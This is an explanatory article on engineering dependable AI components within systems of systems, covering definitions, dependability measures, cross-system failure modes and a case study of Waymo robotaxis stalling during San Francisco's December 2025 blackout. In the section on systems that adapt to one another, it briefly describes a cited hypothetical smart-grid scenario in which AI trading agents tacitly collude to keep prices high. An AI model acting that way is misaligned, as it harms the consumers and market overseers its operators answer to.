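# Engineering dependable AI in systems of systems

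## What systems of systems, dependability and AI components are

A system of systems is a set of systems, each useful and managed on its own, that interact to provide something none of them provides alone. In city traffic, for example, car owners, bus companies, a taxi fleet, the fire service and the traffic-light office each manage their own equipment for their own reasons, and together they move people across the city. Engineers call each member a constituent system. Many constituent systems now contain an AI component, a part that learns its behaviour from data instead of following written rules. It might be a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, or a language model that drafts work orders.

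Dependability is the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. The methods for achieving it matured on aircraft, railway signals and telephone exchanges, where one organisation usually controlled the design and could write down what each part had to do. In a system of systems, no single organisation controls the design, and an AI component lacks a written description of much of what it has to do.

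Space and defence engineers were the first to work on systems of systems, and defence still leads. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, reports 31 IEEE papers on defence, 22 on transport and 10 on health from 2021 to 2023.

### Independence as the test

Taken literally, the phrase "system of systems" does not distinguish one kind of system from another, because even a personal computer is built from systems such as a disk drive and a monitor. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), the systems engineer Mark Maier proposed two tests that most later work has kept. The first is operational independence, which means that if the whole is taken apart, each constituent can still do something useful for its own customers. The second is managerial independence, which means that the constituents "not only can operate independently,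 they do operate independently", so different organisations acquire them and keep running them for their own purposes while they take part in the whole.

A large airliner is complex but fails both tests. Its engines and flight computers do no useful work away from the aircraft, and one manufacturer is responsible for how they fit together. Maier contrasts a missile, whose motor and sensor have no use outside it, with an air defence network, whose radars, missile batteries and command centres can each fight alone. Size and distance do not determine whether a network qualifies. One aboard a single ship can qualify if its units keep some independent command. One spread over hundreds of square miles does not if a single authority buys it, runs it and removes whatever would let the parts work alone.

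Maier argues that a system of systems always costs more than a system built for the same single purpose, because its members duplicate one another's abilities. The duplication also helps the whole keep working when some members fail. Air defence networks, for example, lose capability in steps, and the last fallback is a gunner with binoculars.

The definition now in general use comes from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839, *Systems and software engineering* (2019). It defines a system of systems as a set of systems, or elements of systems, whose interaction yields a "unique capability that none of the constituent systems can accomplish on its own". Lukkien and Tretmans (2025) point out in *Vision and Outlook on Systems-of-Systems in the High-Tech Equipment Industry* that the same could be true of any machine with parts. The standard narrows the definition by describing a constituent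 system as an "independent system" with its own development, management, goals and resources. It lists aircraft as possible constituents of air transportation, along with airports and air traffic management, so an airliner can be both a tightly controlled system to its manufacturer and one constituent of a larger system of systems.

Independence also comes in degrees. Lukkien and Tretmans suggest a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and give the example of a machine whose owner hands part of its management to the owner of the production line where it stands. Partial independence can cause trouble, as Maier shows with the International Space Station, where separate national agencies built parts that could do little without one another. The station relied on one Russian component to stay in orbit, and the organisation in charge of integration had limited power to ensure that it arrived on time,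 or at all.

### Four degrees of central authority

How far engineers can act on a system of systems as a whole depends on who can give orders. Maier distinguished three types: directed, collaborative and virtual. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008), writing about US defence programmes, added a fourth, acknowledged. A companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 21841, also part of *Systems and software engineering* (2019), defines all four.

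| Form | Authority over the whole | Example | What an engineer acting for the whole can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | One owner sets the purpose, and the constituents normally serve it | An integrated air defence network | The constituents themselves, where the owner has the authority and money to demand it |
| Acknowledged | The whole has a manager, objectives and resources, but the constituents keep their own too | A production line with machines from several manufacturers | Shared equipment and interfaces; the inside of a constituent only with its owner's agreement |
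| Collaborative | Members agree on a purpose, and nobody can compel them | The Internet | Shared standards, and the terms on which members refuse one another service |
| Virtual | No central manager and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web, a national economy | The engineer's own constituent, plus published standards that others may ignore |

The examples fit these categories only loosely. Lukkien and Tretmans class the production line as acknowledged or directed, depending on how it is arranged. The Internet began as a directed project of a US defence research agency and later became collaborative. Dahmann and Baldwin found that purely directed systems of systems were rare even in the military. They also found that the acknowledged form was becoming more common, because defence planners wanted new capabilities from systems that were still needed for their original purposes.

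A single city can contain several forms of system of systems. A company that runs driverless taxis directs its own fleet and can change every car overnight. It has no such power over traffic lights, fire engines or a rival's fleet, and can at best agree with their owners on a message format and a phone number for contact.

An engineer with little power over the member systems has to work through the connections between them. Maier even says that the interfaces are the architecture, and he advises designers to choose carefully what they try to control. He praises the group behind the MPEG video standards for standardizing only how a player decodes a video stream. Firms could still compete on encoding, which gave them a reason to join.

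Engineers who treat a collaborative system as directed assume control they do not have. Maier warns that they may count on cooperation across organisational boundaries that will not reliably come, since a member is unlikely to act to its own detriment. Interviews in a German research project, reported by Adler, Elberzhager and Balduf (2024) in *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems*, partly support this. Experts in several industries often named non-technical problems as their first big hurdle, chiefly owners whose needs did not match the overall objective. Mobility experts thought such problems held back shared transport more than the difficulty of building a safe autonomous shuttle did. These are opinions, and the paper uses them to argue for a broader kind of systems engineering, but experts in different fields gave similar answers.

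### Dependability and how failures travel

The usual vocabulary of dependability comes from research on fault-tolerant computing, where Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr gave it its standard form in 2004. It has five attributes:

- Reliability is the continuity of correct service.
- Availability is readiness to give correct service when a user wants it.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings.
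- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system.
- Maintainability is the ease with which engineers can repair and modify it.

Reliability and availability have simple formulas. If a shuttle bus breaks down at a constant average rate λ, its reliability over a time *t*, meaning the chance that it runs that long without a breakdown, is e^(−λ*t*). With one breakdown per 500 hours, that gives about 98 per cent for a ten-hour day. Availability is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. If each repair takes five hours, the shuttle is available 500/505 of the time, or about 99 per cent. Faster repairs raise availability but don't change reliability.

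The attributes can also conflict. A shuttle that stops whenever its sensors give inconsistent readings may be very safe but rarely available. In traffic, a stopped shuttle can also be a hazard to other road users.

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an underlying cause, such as a design mistake or a broken wire, and can lie dormant for years. Once activated, it produces an error, which is a part of the system's internal state that is wrong. The system fails if the error makes the delivered service depart from correct service.

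Suppose a roadside camera unit reports on traffic lanes, and its developers trained its network almost entirely on daytime images. This gap in the training data is a fault. One wet night a lorry breaks down and the network marks the lane as empty, which is an error. The unit then sends "lane clear" to the traffic centre, which is a failure. For the traffic centre, the message is an external fault. Its record of the road is now wrong, so it directs cars into the blocked lane, and each car's navigation system accepts the bad route. Nobody at the traffic centre or the car companies has made a programming mistake. Checking the camera's report against other sensors might have stopped the chain at the boundary between the camera unit and the traffic centre.

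The design of the early Internet had this weakness. Its routers got their information about the network from each other's messages, on what Maier calls a "good intentions" model, so a node that misbehaved by accident could give the rest false information. Algorithms that tolerate such nodes existed, but the designers had not adopted them.

If a service needs ten constituents, each available 99 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten are available together only about 90 per cent of the time. But the failures may not be independent. Ten vehicles that share a map supplier or a trained network may all fail at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

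*Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which proposes a mathematical framework for dependable machine intelligence, raises the more basic objection that the classical attributes apply to systems in isolation and that engineers judge them against static specifications. The first claim seems too strong, since the chain from fault to failure crosses from one system to the next. The second is harder to answer, because "correct service" means service that fits a specification, and each constituent has its own. A driverless taxi that halts in its lane when it is uncertain may be meeting its specification even as it blocks a fire engine. In that case, the city's traffic system has failed although every constituent has met its own specification.

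### Where the AI sits, and what it changes

An AI component can be inside a single constituent, as the lane-watching network is. The other constituents receive only what that constituent sends across its interface, so a check there can catch some of the AI component's errors, and the engineers' work stays fairly close to ordinary practice.

An AI component can also sit in the coordinator, for instance as a learned controller that sets all the traffic lights in a district. This requires someone with the authority to coordinate, so it is found mostly in directed and acknowledged systems of systems. A single error then reaches every constituent that obeys the controller, and neighbouring constituents have little basis for checking its output independently.

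Systems of systems are hardest to analyse when several constituents contain AI and react to one another. For example, two navigation services may both detect an empty side street and send their drivers there, then detect the resulting jam and send them back. Each company can test its own service thoroughly and never see this oscillation, because it is emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction between the services and cannot be identified by examining either one alone. Retraining makes the analysis harder still, since each service then learns from traffic that the other has helped to shape.

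*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a 2026 survey, covers AI agents in the monitoring and control loops of power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. Some of these agents support human operators, and others take over parts of the work. It concludes that trustworthiness cannot be a property of the model alone, because it depends on the timing, safety and resource limits of each domain. The three positions above support the same conclusion, since the same network with the same error rate can be harmless behind a good interface check and dangerous in a coordinator.

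An AI component weakens three assumptions of dependability engineering, wherever it sits in the system. The oldest is that engineers can write a full specification. They can specify every case for a railway interlocking, the logic that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Nobody has managed this for "pedestrian", which includes people in wheelchairs, people in costumes and people carrying mattresses. Developers use training examples in place of a definition, and when the examples don't cover a case, engineers can disagree about whether an output was a failure.

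Testing also assumes that behaviour on tested inputs predicts behaviour on untested ones. Ordinary software, like a neural network, has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers read the code, sort inputs into groups that the program treats alike, and try a few from each group. They cannot identify such groups by reading a neural network. Two images that look the same to a person can receive different labels, so a thousand correct answers support a statistical estimate for similar images but are much weaker evidence of how the network will label an unusual one.

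Changes to AI components are also harder to check. When a programmer alters one module of a conventional program, colleagues can usually trace which other modules it might affect and retest those, but retraining can shift every weight in a network at once. The new version may recognise cyclists better at night but do worse on some other group that nobody retested, so evidence about the old version only partly applies. Managerial independence adds to the problem because the owner of a constituent can retrain it without asking anyone. Even for systems of systems without AI, SEBoK describes end-to-end testing as "difficult if not impossible" when constituents develop on separate schedules.

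In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners from banking, insurance, subsea vehicles and other fields largely agreed that a trustworthy system is robust and repeatable. One in retail banking wanted "a process that performs as planned, is auditable, and has strong traceability". The paper concludes that this definition conflicts with how generative AI is designed to work. That is true of a language model that samples its answers, but repeatability is also too weak a goal, because a fixed perception network can give the same wrong output every time it processes the same image.

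Another interviewee did not trust AI at all and instead trusted the safeguards around the model: human validation, risk assessment and quality gates. Dependability engineering takes a similar approach, roughly in this order. Engineers first identify the hazards, including those that arise only between constituents. They turn the hazards into requirements for the AI component and gather evidence that it meets them. Because that evidence will have gaps, they limit the component with simpler mechanisms that check or override it. They combine whatever guarantees the constituents' owners will give into a guarantee for the whole system, and test the whole in simulation and in service. Finally, they write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by the evidence from all the earlier steps, that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

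## How AI systems that work alone fail when joined

Owners usually test a constituent system before connecting it to others, and they hope the results will still hold afterwards. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) sets two conditions for this. The component must behave in the assembled system much as it did in testing, so that engineers can trace any departure to the integration. Engineers must also be able to work out the assembled system's behaviour from its parts and their specified interactions. AI components make both conditions harder to meet. A trained network may respond differently when a connected system's output drifts away from the test data, and two adaptive systems can interact in ways that nobody specified.

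In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) warned US national security agencies that AI systems "each developed and tested in isolation" can behave in harmful ways when they interact. They listed this among the unintentional failures of AI. Some of the systems may belong to allies or adversaries, which rules out testing them all together first.

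### Where the list of problems comes from

The largest attempt to collect such problems is DynaSoS, a project of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, funded by the German research ministry. The name is short for "dynamic systems of systems", whose members join, leave and adapt during operation. Adler, Elberzhager and colleagues report interviews with 97 people from 83 organisations, 72 of them German, in *A Research Roadmap for Trustworthy Dynamic Systems of Systems*. A journal article on the same project, *Defining and Researching "Dynamic Systems of Systems"* (2024), gives the number of people as 103, with the additional six all in the smart cities group.

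The interviews mainly helped the team describe future systems in fields such as farming, health and energy. Most of the technical problems came from a literature search. Two researchers screened 160 documents and kept 91. The team extracted 241 challenges from these and sorted them into 58 groups. After a series of workshops, six of them with outside experts (17 in all), the team settled on 24 research challenges for the roadmap.

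For a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Lukkien and Tretmans interviewed an unstated number of companies that make or supply high-tech equipment. Chipmaking machines, large printers and MRI scanners used to stand alone but now have to fit into a customer's workflow. The report lists six concerns, most of them practical: how to prepare a machine for a production line its maker has never seen, how to configure it without building a different version for every customer, how to speed up a line of machines when only their interfaces are accessible, and how to test a machine when the machines it will work with are not available. A separate list of general challenges closely follows a 2013 book by Tretmans and two colleagues, so it is a fair guide to what was already difficult before today's AI.

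*A Review on Integrating Autonomy Into System of Systems* (Torkjazi and Raz, 2024) examines how the difficulties of three research fields, systems of systems, machine learning and autonomous systems, compound one another when independent systems with AI are joined. It covers 198 papers, according to *A Systems Engineering Methodology for Integrating Autonomy with System of Systems* (Torkjazi, 2024). The review groups the difficulties under four headings: foundations; emergence, safety and performance; architecture and integration; and test and evaluation.

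The foundations need work partly because systems-of-systems research and AI research use the word "autonomy" differently. In systems-of-systems research, an autonomous system has its own owner and purpose, while in AI research it senses, decides and acts without a human operator. A rescue helicopter with a human pilot can be autonomous only in the first sense, and a self-flying drone that belongs entirely to the rescue service can be autonomous only in the second. Torkjazi describes seven levels of the second kind in a search-and-rescue case, from a drone that an operator flies by hand to one that finds the target, plans the rescue and carries it out. According to George Mason University's slides of the same title (2024), systems-of-systems research has no such scale.

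These methods are good at finding out what worries engineers, but they cannot show how often a problem occurs or how much damage it does. The DynaSoS team recruited interviewees through its own network and asked about systems "at least several years beyond the status quo", so nobody had yet seen those systems fail. Its literature search also excluded primary studies that present solutions and evaluations, where measurements would usually appear. Lukkien and Tretmans found that their companies' concerns matched three existing research agendas, but this is mild support at best because the agendas draw on much of the same literature.

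Many of the difficulties are older than AI. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) attributes the trouble with ordinary systems of systems to independent management, legacy equipment, continuous change and emergent behaviour on a scale rarely seen in other engineering. The DynaSoS article lists six characteristics of its systems. Four restate the classic characteristics of systems of systems, and the other two, AI-based autonomy and heavy dependence on data, are additions.

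### Data with two meanings

AI systems that each work as designed can fail when joined because their engineers gave the same message different meanings, even if the message arrives intact. For example, a weeding robot might send "row clear" to a farm's data platform when its camera network detects no more weeds. If a harvester from another manufacturer is designed to treat "clear" as free of obstacles, it will drive down the row at full speed, even with a deer lying in it.

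This can happen in any system of systems. Lukkien and Tretmans note that differences in format and meaning are frequent when a system has to work with partners its designers did not know about. Standards help, but several versions of one standard may be in use at once. In their roadmap, Adler and colleagues identify a deeper cause, which is that the engineers of the sending system don't know how others will use its data and so can't tell which of their assumptions will matter. The designers of the weeding robot, for example, had no reason to document that its camera ignores animals.

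Information about trustworthiness can be lost when systems from different industries are joined. Safety engineers grade critical information by how much confidence a receiver may place in it, but carmakers and farm machinery makers use different scales. An IEEE working group is developing a common format.

An AI component makes the meaning of a message harder to specify. A programmer can define "obstacle" as anything taller than 30 centimetres, but for a trained detector, what counts as an obstacle depends on how people labelled thousands of images, and an interface document can't fully capture that. Meaning is even harder to specify for agents built on language models because, as *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out, they exchange unstructured text.

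### Answers without their uncertainty

A perception network normally produces a score for each possible answer, but the interface often passes on only the top answer, without its score. For example, a roadside camera unit might send "lane clear" whenever its network gives an empty lane a probability above 75 per cent. If the scores are accurate, one in five of the messages sent at a score of 80 per cent is wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for route advice, since drivers can see a blocked lane for themselves, but it is far too high for a driverless lorry that treats the message as permission to pull out on a blind bend. The camera's owner chose the threshold for route advice, and the lorry's software cannot recover the original score.

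Sending a confidence score with each answer helps, but the receiver then has to combine several scores. If a manoeuvre is safe only when three reports are all correct, and each is 80 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, if their errors are independent. The chance is 80 per cent if the errors always coincide and 40 per cent if no two errors ever coincide. The receiver cannot choose among these figures without knowing how the other systems produced their reports. Adler and colleagues list the combination of dependent uncertainties as an open research question.

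Conventional sensors are uncertain too, but their makers can usually state a tolerance that holds under known conditions. A neural network's confidence score can be wrong, and it is often high even for images unlike anything in the training data. The roadmap attributes this uncertainty to the model, unrepresentative data, and use outside the scope its developers intended. The risk of such use is probably greater in a system of systems, where other owners decide what to do with the output.

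### A model that its neighbour's owner retrains

When one model takes another's output as its input, a change to the first can make the second less accurate. Suppose the roadside unit overestimates the distance to a queue by 20 metres at night. The traffic centre trains its own model on the unit's reports and on records of where queues really formed, so the model learns to subtract 20 metres at night. Later the supplier retrains the unit's network and removes the error. The traffic centre's night-time predictions are now 20 metres too short, although its staff have changed nothing and the supplier's tests show an improvement.

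Entanglement is a problem even inside one product. *Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) reports that the perception part of a driving system can easily contain more than 30 models, and that retraining them leads to a combinatorial explosion. Just two versions of each of 30 models give 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion. A single developer can at least freeze one combination, test it and release it. Independent owners have no shared point at which to do this, and the supplier of the camera unit may not know that the traffic centre's model exists. The mechanism is the same between owners, but the paper deals with single products, so it provides no evidence about how often the problem occurs between them.

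Uncoordinated change also causes problems in systems without AI. Lukkien and Tretmans warn of partial upgrades, in which only some of the constituents that need to update together do so. Autosys, the platform that handles all motor vehicle transactions in Norway, connects more than twenty systems from different government departments and agencies. An experience report on Autosys published by the Agile Alliance describes misaligned development plans, incomplete integration designs and test scenarios, and too little automated testing.

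Changes to conventional software tend to leave traces, such as a new message field or version number, and incompatible software often stops with an error. A retrained neural network can still send plausible values through the same interface and in the same format, so nothing alerts the owner of the receiving system to the change.

Owners can't solve this by never retraining. Adler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous system that went on sale before anyone could reasonably foresee that people would wear masks. If masks make its behaviour unsafe, the maker has to change the system. Changing it after sale conflicts with established certification, in which authorities check a product before it reaches the market.

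### Systems that adapt to one another

The two navigation services that send drivers back and forth between the same streets form a feedback loop. A simple calculation shows why testing each system separately misses such loops.

Home batteries that charge when electricity is cheap can make its price unstable if a neighbourhood has enough of them. When the price falls, the batteries charge, which raises demand and pushes the next price up. Suppose each battery's response moves the next price by 0.1 per cent of the original change, in the opposite direction. With 500 batteries, the combined response is 50 per cent, so each price swing is half the size of the last and the market settles. With 2,000 batteries using the same controller, the combined response is 200 per cent, so each swing is twice the size of the last until the batteries reach their limits. A manufacturer that tests one controller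 against recorded prices will not discover this instability, because the recorded prices do not change when the battery charges.

Batteries that follow a fixed rule would behave the same way, so this failure does not require AI. But with fixed rules, the grid operator can measure the combined response once and set a safe limit. When the controllers keep learning, their responses change and the limit goes out of date. The controllers may also learn similar strategies from the same prices.

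*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines several such patterns in an imagined smart grid. In one, trading agents follow each other's moves and make prices volatile. In another, agents collude tacitly, which normally means keeping prices high without agreeing to. Different kinds of AI agent can also cause chaotic price movements when they interact. The scenarios are based on recent research into intelligent systems, but they show what could happen in a grid rather than recording real events.

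Other interactions stop the work. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* warns that deadlocks and livelocks can occur even when engineers have shown that each agent is safe on its own. Two driverless lorries that meet on a narrow quarry road may each wait indefinitely for the other, which is a deadlock. If they instead keep reversing to make room and then advancing and meeting again, they are in a livelock. In both cases, neither lorry breaks the rule against collisions. A central controller could decide who goes first, but according to the paper, a single controller is impractical for very large systems because of delays, limited capacity and the consequences if it fails. Complete decentralisation makes coordination harder and emergent behaviour less predictable.

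### Shared models and suppliers

Separate ownership can make constituent systems look more independent than they are. Two delivery companies may have their own vehicles, staff and insurers but buy the same perception network. If the network's training data contained no examples of a new type of roadworks barrier, both fleets are likely to misread the barrier at the same place on the same night. A traffic centre that checks one company's reports against the other's would then take the matching errors as confirmation.

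Common-cause failures are older than AI, but AI increases the number of shared parts, because large models are expensive to train and many companies buy or adapt an existing one. Adler and colleagues observe that only a few organisations can train very large text models, although their concern is dependence on those firms for software tools. Models from different suppliers can also make the same mistakes if the suppliers used the same public datasets.

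This problem has been studied less than the others. The DynaSoS roadmap mentions common-cause failure when it discusses running several copies of a safety-critical program and letting them vote. Identical copies have the same design faults, so they can all vote for the same wrong answer. Lukkien and Tretmans do not include shared models among their companies' concerns. Systems can also depend on the same people, as robotaxis in difficulty did during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, when they relied on a single pool of remote staff.

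### No view of the whole

Lukkien and Tretmans explain that without central control, it is hard to tell at any moment which constituent systems are present, which are working properly, and whether the information they process is valid. They argue that a system of systems therefore has to handle information about itself alongside its ordinary data. For instance, a traffic management system would monitor the quality of its data streams as well as the traffic.

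Output on a production line may drop because of the combined timing of several independently designed machines, even when each is within its own specification. A manufacturer may have no access to the data its equipment generates in a customer's factory. Causes are even harder to find when their effects appear far away. The DynaSoS article cites research in which a single vehicle's lane change leads to a traffic jam several kilometres away. According to the roadmap, effects may also appear late or in a different system, so the owner of the system that caused the problem may never learn of it.

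AI components also make status reports less informative. Conventional equipment can often detect and report a broken sensor or a missed deadline. A neural network that receives images through a dirty lens still delivers its results on time and in the right format, so the unit may keep reporting that it is healthy. A control room could therefore see a green status for every constituent while several of them are sending false information.

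Adler and colleagues ask who should manage information about the whole system of systems, "if anyone". The same gap in responsibility weakens security, because an operator may dismiss an attack that does little harm to one constituent system but a great deal to the others.

### Managerial obstacles and technical ones

Experts in the DynaSoS project often named non-technical problems as their first big hurdle, and the project's roadmap reports that serious technical challenges were often not the main obstacle for most stakeholders. In their paper on sustainability, Adler and colleagues explain that the people involved lack the right incentives, face obstructive regulations, or cannot finance the change.

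The best support for this view is that industry has not adopted an existing technical solution. Fraunhofer researchers have developed digital certificates that let a machine signal to others, during operation, how far they may rely on it. This directly addresses the loss of uncertainty information. The DynaSoS article describes the technology as highly mature but not yet adopted, mainly because a collaboration feature has little value to a customer until other products have it too. For example, a tractor with an open control interface makes sense only if compatible implements are on the market.

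One way to test the managerial explanation is to imagine that a single company owned every constituent and could give any order it liked.

| Problem | What the single owner could do | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Data with two meanings | Impose one set of definitions | Describing the exact limits of a learned category |
| Lost uncertainty | Require a confidence figure with every answer | Combining figures whose errors depend on one another |
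| Retraining | Release all updates together | Testing enough combinations of models |
| Mutual adaptation | Limit how strongly each system responds | Predicting what systems that keep learning will do together |
| Shared models | Buy from several suppliers | Finding errors that come from similar training data |
| No view of the whole | Collect data from every constituent | Recognising a wrong answer that looks normal |

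Authority would help with all six problems but fully solve none of them. AI has added most of what would remain, and some of that persists even under a single developer, as in the driving systems with more than 30 models.

The TNO interviews allow a rough comparison. Production lines and similar systems are mostly directed or acknowledged, so somebody already has authority over the whole. Lukkien and Tretmans find that leadership is less of a concern there. The companies interviewed worry instead about integration, performance and testing. The two groups also differ in country and industry, so authority may not be the only reason for the contrast.

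Timing may also explain the difference. The DynaSoS experts were discussing systems that mostly do not exist yet, and the people who want to build them first have to persuade other owners to take part. Entangled models and unstable prices cause trouble only after the owners have connected their systems.

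## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers. Traffic lights went dark, and cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Some blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

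### The systems and their owners

Pacific Gas and Electric, a private utility, runs the power grid. Its outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). The city runs the traffic lights, the Muni buses and trams, and the emergency services. Waymo runs the cars and the remote assistance that advises them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo has 70 remote staff for about 3,000 cars across the country. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Strictly speaking, the cars and the remote staff form a single constituent system, but the failure occurred in the link between them.

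No one manages the whole system of systems. The city cannot regulate robotaxis, because California gives that power to two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses them to carry passengers. City dispatchers can send "avoid the area" messages to robotaxi companies and call a Waymo hotline for emergency crews, but they can't give the cars orders. The arrangement falls between a collaborative system of systems and a virtual one.

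### Why the cars waited

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes its software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car stays where it is until the assistant answers. The assistant does not drive the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends advice about the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds.

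Waymo gave its explanation three days after the blackout in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in their confirmation requests. The requests backed up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

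A small staff can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. During the blackout, hundreds of cars had the same problem at once. This was in effect a common-cause failure, although nothing in the cars had broken. When a car was uncertain at a dark junction, it waited for an answer from the staff, as its designers intended.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

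Most of the times in this section come from two filings to the Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) answered a judge's questions on 30 January. The city's agencies responded two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on dispatch records. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. Its story also ran in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

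| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:18 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation; the first crew finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
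| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo blocks one of the units | SFMTA |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Mawakana about the blocked fire engine | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
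| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

The two filings are hard to reconcile for the early afternoon. Waymo reports that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Yet one was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, and the first complaint to the city's 311 line about a stalled Waymo at a dark junction came at about 2:30 pm, according to Lightsource. Both accounts can be true if there were few early stops. But the backlog formed at about 5 pm, more than two and a half hours after the car blocked the firefighters, so it is probably not the only cause of the stops.

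Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly either. It stopped new bookings, but cars heading to a depot or parking place presumably still had to cross the same dark junctions. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's incident manager Sam Cooper said the company had not cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on Waymo's hotline, which emergency crews needed to get cars moved. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for these delays too, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

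There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency centre. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### What the counts mean

The figure of nearly 1,600 long stops comes from Waymo's own filing, which lists 1,593 "stoppage events" for its fleet in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The regulator defines such an event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED and SFCTA both reported these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so each stopped almost twice on average.

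The figure is also a poor measure of how much the cars blocked traffic. Waymo points out that it includes stops in ordinary congestion and some that had nothing to do with dark traffic lights. But it also counts a 40-minute stop the same as a two-minute one. The city asked for the stops' durations and locations, which Waymo treats as confidential. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a judge reprimanded the company for at first withholding even the total as a trade secret.

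More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that emergency crews moved a car twice. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63 retrievals. The city, however, recorded at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved cars. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

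The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo blocked a Muni vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. City staff consider the count a serious undercount because they put their normal duties before paperwork. They also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day against an average of 2,785, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. Neither filing estimates how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused.

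### A queue in numbers

Waymo's filing does not give the rates at which requests arrived or staff answered them, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose 70 remote assistants can clear 80 requests a minute, a little over one each. On a normal evening, 60 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. When the lights fail, arrivals rise by half to 90 a minute, and the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 30 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits 300/80 = 3.75 minutes.

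The queue cannot grow larger than the fleet, and its growth slows well before that because a waiting car sends no further requests. If 800 cars produce 90 requests a minute when all of them are moving, then with *Q* cars waiting, the others produce 90 × (800 − *Q*)/800. The queue stops growing when this equals the 80 a minute that the staff can clear, which happens at about 89 cars and a wait of just over a minute. It reaches 300 only if something keeps arrivals high, such as more junctions losing power or more cars driving into the area.

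Congestion lengthens the queue because an assistant needs longer to judge a crowded junction. If the staff's capacity falls from 80 requests a minute to 60, the same formula gives a queue of 267 cars, three times as long as before, and a wait of about four and a half minutes. This count excludes cars stuck behind a waiting robotaxi.

Some of those stuck cars may be robotaxis too. If five of them are lined up at a dark junction, all with requests pending, none can move until an assistant answers the front car. If the assistant answers the fifth car first, that answer may be out of date by the time the road ahead clears.

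### Smith's reading and the demands for regulation

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which Smith argues is difficult when the cars and their remote assistance treat each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a broader system. He also suspects that the industry has inadequate methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the available staff can handle, which would make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

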